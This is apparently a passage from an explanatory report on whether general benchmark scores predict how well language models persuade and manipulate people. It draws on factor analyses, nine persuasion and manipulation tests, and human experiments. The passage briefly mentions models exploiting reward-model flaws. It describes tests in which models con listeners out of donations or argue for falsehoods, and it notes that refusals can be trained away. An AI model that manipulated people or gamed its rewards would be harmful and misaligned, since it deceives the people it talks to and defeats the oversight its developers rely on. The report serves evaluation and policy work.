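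*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning training. It proposes, based on psychological experiments and published benchmark results, that the training makes models' existing theory-of-mind skills more robust without giving them new ways to reason. If so, the benefit might be small on standard questions and larger on unfamiliar variations, which could reconcile the two papers' findings.

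*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model directly on theory-of-mind questions, but what the model learned did not carry over to other tests of the same ability. Training gains can also be misleading. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that a model could reach up to 99% accuracy on some tasks by exploiting patterns in the questions. For instance, if the correct answer were always the first place mentioned in a story, a model could score perfectly without tracking anyone's beliefs.

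Zhong and colleagues then used four datasets without such shortcuts. Reinforcement learning with explicit reasoning worked better than supervised fine-tuning, particularly on complex questions such as what one person thinks another believes. It also outperformed reinforcement learning without reasoning by 7% on average. Reasoning training can therefore improve theory of mind when the rewarded tasks include social questions, but training on mathematics and code does not reliably do so.

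### Persuasion after reasoning training

No published experiment seems to have measured how well a model persuades people before and after reasoning training. Theory-of-mind scores are a poor substitute, because o3 was more persuasive than humans even though it was bad at finding out what a listener knew. DeepSeek-R1 moved simulated listeners about twice as far as GPT-4o did, but the two models differ in much more than reasoning training.

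Training a model to reason could make it more or less persuasive. A model that reasons before replying might choose better arguments and make fewer mistakes. But a model trained only to reach correct answers might explain them badly, as R1-Zero did, and people might stop reading before they reached its best argument.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would make a useful comparison because they share a base model and R1 scores 6.7 points higher on the index. With the slope estimated above, R1 would have to be 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points more persuasive than V3 to match its technical gain. If it were only as persuasive as V3, its social and technical capability would have diverged in the opposite direction from GPT-4o's. The direction of divergence therefore depends on what developers reward.

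How much post-training raises a capability may also depend on how long developers can keep rewarding it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on checkable answers for 10,400 steps but used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training, because longer training on those rewards could teach the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. Persuasion can be checked against a real outcome, but a person has to report an opinion after each conversation. Until developers have a faster measure that is equally hard to game, they can raise technical capability further through reinforcement learning than they can raise persuasiveness.

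## Whether benchmark scores predict social influence

The fourth premise is that benchmark scores do not reflect changes in social influence. It needs testing on models that have both benchmark and influence scores, because benchmarks could predict influence on people without measuring it. The best-known analyses of how benchmarks relate to each other did not include influence. Newer studies that measure both find that general capability predicts some kinds of persuasion fairly well and others not at all, partly because capable models often refuse to manipulate.

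### Factor analysis in a small example

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. The table gives invented scores for five models on three technical tests, in percent, and the models' persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 30 | 8 |
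| B | 50 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 50 | 7 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 70 | 9 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 60 | 11 |

Mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both knowledge and coding, and those two correlate with each other at 0.7. The simplest explanation is a single factor behind all three tests:

z = λF + e.

Here z is a model's standardised score on a test, F is the model's level on the factor, λ is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on the factor), and e is the part of the score specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The three correlations then give loadings of 0.96 for mathematics and 0.84 for both knowledge and coding. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains, which averages 77% across the three tests.

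One factor explains 77% of the variance in scores on the tests analyzed. Those tests did not include persuasion, so deleting or shuffling the persuasion data would not change the figure.

Persuasion correlates at 0.3 with each technical test, so its loading on the shared factor is about 0.34, and that factor explains about 12% of its variance. Researchers need several tests of influence, not just one, to tell whether the other 88% is noise or a separate social skill. Two tests with loadings of 0.34 should correlate at only 0.12 if they share nothing but this factor. If they correlated at 0.6, a second, social factor would be needed to explain the difference.

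### The tests that researchers included

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an early factor analysis of language models. It used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. The table shows how one version of the analysis grouped the tasks.

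| Factor | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K, MATH, two pattern-matching tasks, MMLU, TruthfulQA, LegalSupport, BBQ, CivilComments |
| Comprehension | NaturalQuestions, QuAC, BoolQ, NarrativeQA, OpenbookQA, HellaSwag, WikiFact, XSUM, CNN/DailyMail, RAFT, IMDB, bAbI, Dyck |
| Language modelling | The Pile, ICE, TwitterAAE, BLiMP |
| None | LSAT |

Of these tasks, the closest to social skill are judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB), spotting toxic comments (CivilComments) and avoiding social stereotypes (BBQ), but none of them requires the model to persuade anyone.

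Larger models did better on all three factors, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.70. Instruction-tuned models did better on reasoning (0.44) but worse on language modelling (−0.50), the next-token prediction that pretraining teaches. So even among technical skills, post-training was associated with a mix of gains and losses rather than the general improvement seen with size. The evidence is weak, because 29 models are few for this kind of analysis, the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, and the tuned models were often newer.

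A more recent analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found only one factor in Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The two results may differ only because they came from different tests. A language-modelling factor can't appear without next-token prediction tests, just as a social factor can't appear without tests of influence.

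In people, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance in cognitive test scores, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). The paper leaves open whether the equivalent factor in language models reflects intelligence or only "artificial achievement". If developers improve mathematics, coding and science together because customers want all three, the scores will rise together even if the skills have little in common. Persuasiveness would then follow the general factor only in models whose developers had also improved persuasiveness.

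Epoch AI's data also show that Claude models are strong in software engineering, a pattern that a single dimension doesn't capture. But neither Epoch's index nor the analysis by Burnell and colleagues includes a measure of influence on people, so neither can provide a loading for it.

### Nine tests of persuasion on fifteen models

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) measured both persuasion and general capability in the same models. It adapted nine published automated tests of persuasion and ran them on 15 models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1 mini, rather than a person, played the listener wherever a test needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. For general capability, the study averaged each model's standardised scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval,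 a test of following instructions.

The researchers sorted the tests into rational persuasion, which appeals openly to the listener's reasoning, and manipulation, which covertly exploits it. The table shows how closely each test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Raise a listener's support for a social or political claim | Rational | 0.90 |
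| Rationale | Justify the choice of one debate argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text written by a person more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get a listener to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a resistant listener into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
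| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain a donation | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince a listener of a factual falsehood | Manipulation | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a debate among three models | Manipulation | Left out as unreliable |

These are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1.

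General capability is a moderate to good predictor of rational persuasion. This counts against the strongest version of the fourth premise, that benchmark scores carry no information about influence. The correlation between general capability and manipulation ranges from clearly positive to clearly negative.

The persuasion tests also correlated poorly with one another. Across the eight reliable tests, the mean correlation between rankings was 0.25, and the highest correlation between any two was only 0.73. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. The mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller or older models, which the researchers ran themselves, and 0.00 among the five they treated as frontier models. Most tests placed the smallest models near the bottom but ranked the rest in different orders.

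Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the weak correlations between tests. To check reliability, the researchers split each test's items in half and found that scores on the two halves correlated at 0.82 or more for the eight reliable tests. They then estimated how well two tests would correlate without noise by dividing their observed correlation by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities. This correction raised the mean correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29.

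Some of the agreement that remained came from general capability. If two tests both favour capable models, their rankings will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. The partial correlation removes this effect:

ρ_ab·C = (ρ_ab − ρ_aC ρ_bC) / √((1 − ρ_aC²)(1 − ρ_bC²)).

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate with each other at 0.56. Subjective Opinion correlates with capability at 0.90, and Reduce Meat does at 0.63. The product of those two figures is 0.57, so controlling for capability reduces their correlation with each other to about −0.01. For False Claim and Reduce Meat, controlling for capability instead raises the correlation from −0.11 to 0.39.

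Controlling for general capability lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.15. A shared persuasive skill separate from general capability would produce strong positive correlations even after this correction, so a mean of 0.15 is only weak evidence of one. Either the tests measure several different skills, or something else is distorting the rankings.

### What refusals do to the rankings

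Every test instructs the model to persuade, so a model that refuses scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational persuasion tests and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. It refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every episode of MakeMePay.

A single model that refuses selectively can make two rankings look unrelated. Suppose two tests rank five models in the same order, except that the first-place model on one test is last on the other. That model's rank differs by 4 and each of the others' by 1, so Σd² is 20 and ρ is 0. With 15 models, moving the first-place model to last would lower ρ only to 0.63. The zero correlation among the five frontier models is therefore less striking than it looks, since it could come largely from one or two models that refuse selectively.

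When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refused and empty attempts, the mean correlation across all 15 models rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of the rise came from removing one result, Claude Fable 5.1's zero on MakeMeSay.

Models also declined tasks in ways that a search for refusals would miss. In False Claim, the model had to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood instead of defending it. When it argued as asked, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models.

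More capable models tended to score lower on False Claim because they declined more often to argue for the false claim. The correlation between capability and the rate of declining was 0.76, and the correlation between that rate and the score was −0.81. GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 64% of its paragraphs. If its corrections never led the listener to the false answer, it would succeed in 91% of the other 36%, for a score of 33%. A model that declined 12% of the time, the lowest rate in the study, and succeeded at the median rate in the rest would score 55%. Counting only the paragraphs that supported the false claim raised False Claim's mean correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

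The 91% probably overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's persuasiveness slightly. The model in effect chose which falsehoods to defend, and it may have chosen the more plausible ones. GPT-4.1 mini was also both the listener and the judge of whether a paragraph supported the claim, so the paragraphs it counted as attempts may be the ones it found easiest to believe.

### A gap made only of willingness

Post-training that makes a model refuse can push it below the trend, as in an earlier example. If the most capable models refuse most often, the trend can reverse. The table shows results for three invented models on a manipulation test.

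| General capability | Success when trying | Share declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Middle | 70% | 40% | 42% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 18% |

More capable models are better at manipulation when they try, but their manipulation scores are lower. A line fitted to these scores would make more capable models look like worse manipulators. If someone retrained the most capable model to decline only 10% of the time, its manipulation score would rise from 18% to 81%. Its benchmark scores would hardly change, because few benchmark questions give a model a reason to refuse. Compared with the trend, the model would now seem far more influential than expected, although its success rate when trying was 90% both before and after retraining.

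Willingness also doesn't change consistently from one generation of models to the next. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that newer GPT and Claude models were better than their predecessors at refusing to persuade people of extreme views, while Gemini models got worse. So a score on a manipulation test can rise or fall with a developer's latest safety training.

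### How far the fifteen models can take the argument

In all of these tests, a language model played the listener. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model on two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83, so the choice of listener mattered somewhat. The persona the listener played could matter much more. On Reduce Meat, the rankings from an easily persuaded persona and a resistant one correlated at −0.30. If changing the persona can change the rankings this much, real people might also rank the models differently.

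The measure of general capability, accuracy on 300 MMLU-Pro questions, is also crude. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. All three scored above 90%, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The measure separates weak models from strong ones but can hardly rank the strongest, so it can't show whether capability predicts persuasion among them.

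With 15 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.27, which is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but not a correlation of 0.50 from one of 0.65. The division into rational persuasion and manipulation is also tentative. The five rational tests correlated at 0.56 on average and the three manipulation tests at 0.03, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for having tried 18 ways of grouping the tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite some outside support from Zaman and colleagues, who studied six models in six manipulation tasks and found that the rankings correlated at only 0.055.

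### Seven models and 19,145 people

Experiments on people avoid the problem of simulated listeners, and models rarely refuse to take part when the experiments use ordinary political issues. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models in August 2025 and four in November, with Grok 4 in both experiments. The models discussed either raising the American minimum wage to $15 or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A model refused to persuade only once in thousands of conversations.

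The researchers compared the share of people who took the model's side afterwards with the share in a control group. Because the effect is a difference in shares of people, it is not comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 agreement scale. In August, the average effect was 20.3 percentage points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage.

Claude models had the largest effects in both experiments, and Grok 4 generally had the smallest. This ranking doesn't closely match technical benchmark results. Chen and colleagues note that xAI, which makes Grok, reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. Yet in August, Grok 4 was no more persuasive than GPT-4.1 on immigration and less persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4 on both issues.

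It is harder to tell whether newer models persuade people better, because the two experiments differed. In August the models argued one fixed side of each issue, while in November they argued against whatever the person already believed. Grok 4's effect on the immigration issue fell from 18.8 points to 12.0, which shows how much the design matters. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so it can serve as a common reference. The table shows how many percentage points ahead of Grok 4 each other model was.

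| Family | August model | Immigration | Minimum wage | November model | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4 | +3.6 | +3.2 | Sonnet 4.5 | +7.3 | +6.0 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | +2.1 | +1.4 | Gemini 3 | +3.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT | GPT-4.1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | GPT-5 | +3.8 | +3.8 |

In all three families, the newer model had a larger lead over Grok 4 on both issues. The increases range from 1.1 to 4.8 points, with margins of error of up to about 5 points on the minimum wage, so no single comparison is conclusive. The comparisons also aren't independent, because they all use Grok 4 as the baseline. If Grok 4 was unusually weak in November, perhaps because it is poor at arguing against people's existing views, every other model would seem to have improved.

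Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more politically persuasive. They point out that the 2025 models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study in a similar setting, using Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between a chatbot and an advertisement. In the August immigration experiment, the advertisement moved 13.5% of people and the models moved 20.3%. But newer models differ from older ones in post-training as well as general capability, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The weak results for Grok 4 suggest that a high score on a hard exam isn't enough to make a model persuasive.

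### How the instruction changes the order

The ranking of models by their effect on people also depends on how researchers ask for persuasion. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade. The other half used an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, which had been the most effective instruction in the British experiments. With the plain instruction in November, GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 17.4%. With the information instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 20.3% and GPT-5 only 11.0%. The margins of error are too wide to say which model was better under the plain instruction. However, GPT models did worse with the information instruction in both experiments, since the effect of GPT-4.1 also fell, from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

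In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, such as citing sources or appealing to values. Urging the person to take a concrete action, like calling a state representative, had the strongest association with opinion change. GPT-5 did this most under the plain instruction, which suggests that the information instruction may have suppressed it. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change. Knowledge benchmarks don't measure whether a model urges action, though this strategy could be a result of persuasion as much as a cause, since a model may well wait to suggest action until the person has been persuaded.

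In the policy experiments of the 2026 study of expert human persuaders, every model received the information instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently their best model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 ahead of GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. If the information instruction helps Claude and hurts GPT, it could have produced part of this ranking.

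Epoch's index allows a rough prediction for the two OpenAI models in this group. GPT-5 scores 150, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o probably scores about 136. If GPT-5.4 is at least as capable as GPT-5, the slope estimated earlier, of 0.17 to 0.30 percentage points of persuasion per index point, predicts that GPT-5.4 would be at least 2.4 to 4.2 points more persuasive than that GPT-4o. Clark lists the two together, behind both Claude models, but his ranking can't confirm or refute the prediction because he gives no margins and the models did not all take part in the same experiments. Opus 4.1 ranks ahead of GPT-5.4 despite being older, so the ranking doesn't follow release date.

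Newer models probably persuade people somewhat better than their predecessors from the same developer. Release dates and benchmark scores are much less useful for comparing the persuasiveness of models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Grok 4, about 7 points across both issues, was larger than any gain between generations in the table.

### Arguments from inability

Developers can argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to do a particular kind of harm. For manipulation, modest scores on general capability benchmarks may not be enough to support this argument.

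How well a general capability score predicts persuasiveness depends on the correlation between the two. If both scores follow normal distributions and the correlation is 0.9, a model one standard deviation below average in capability has a 2% chance of being more persuasive than average. The chance rises to 23% with a correlation of 0.6, which is close to that for most of the rational persuasion tests, and to 50% with no correlation. Modest capability scores are therefore some evidence against unusual persuasiveness, but rarely enough to rule it out.

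The argument is sound for models too weak to stay on topic or finish the task, and the smallest models ranked near the bottom in most of the nine tests. It is much less reliable for a mid-sized model that argues coherently.

A low score on a manipulation test doesn't prove inability either, since it can come from refusal, as with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. A developer may still rely on refusals to keep a model safe, but that is an argument about safeguards and requires different evidence, such as how easily a user can talk the model out of refusing. The argument also fails if someone can retrain the model to stop refusing, as Dalmiere and colleagues did with a Llama model.

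Fine-tuned versions of a model need their own persuasion tests, even if their benchmark scores match the original's, because further training can change how often a model agrees to persuade and how well it does so. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that OpenAI runs MakeMePay and MakeMeSay on its models both before and after safety mitigations. Testing the earlier version gives a better estimate of ability because it refuses less often. A determined user might still exceed that estimate, for example by adding a reward model for persuasion.

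Regulators and some developers already treat manipulation as a separate risk. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. They cite Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (2025) as an example of a developer adding manipulation to the capabilities it evaluates before deployment.

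A developer that commits to assessing manipulation can still choose from very different tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another, so a developer could truthfully report very different results for the same model. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question and stating what the model had to do in each. They also recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones such as correcting the claim, separately from success, and measuring general capability on the same models.

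Limiting the commitment to the most capable models is a reasonable way to set priorities, because those models carry many other risks and the weakest ones persuade hardly anyone. For manipulation, though, this approach assumes that more capable models are more influential. A small open model trained to persuade could fall outside the group that providers must assess, and its benchmark scores would give no reason to include it.
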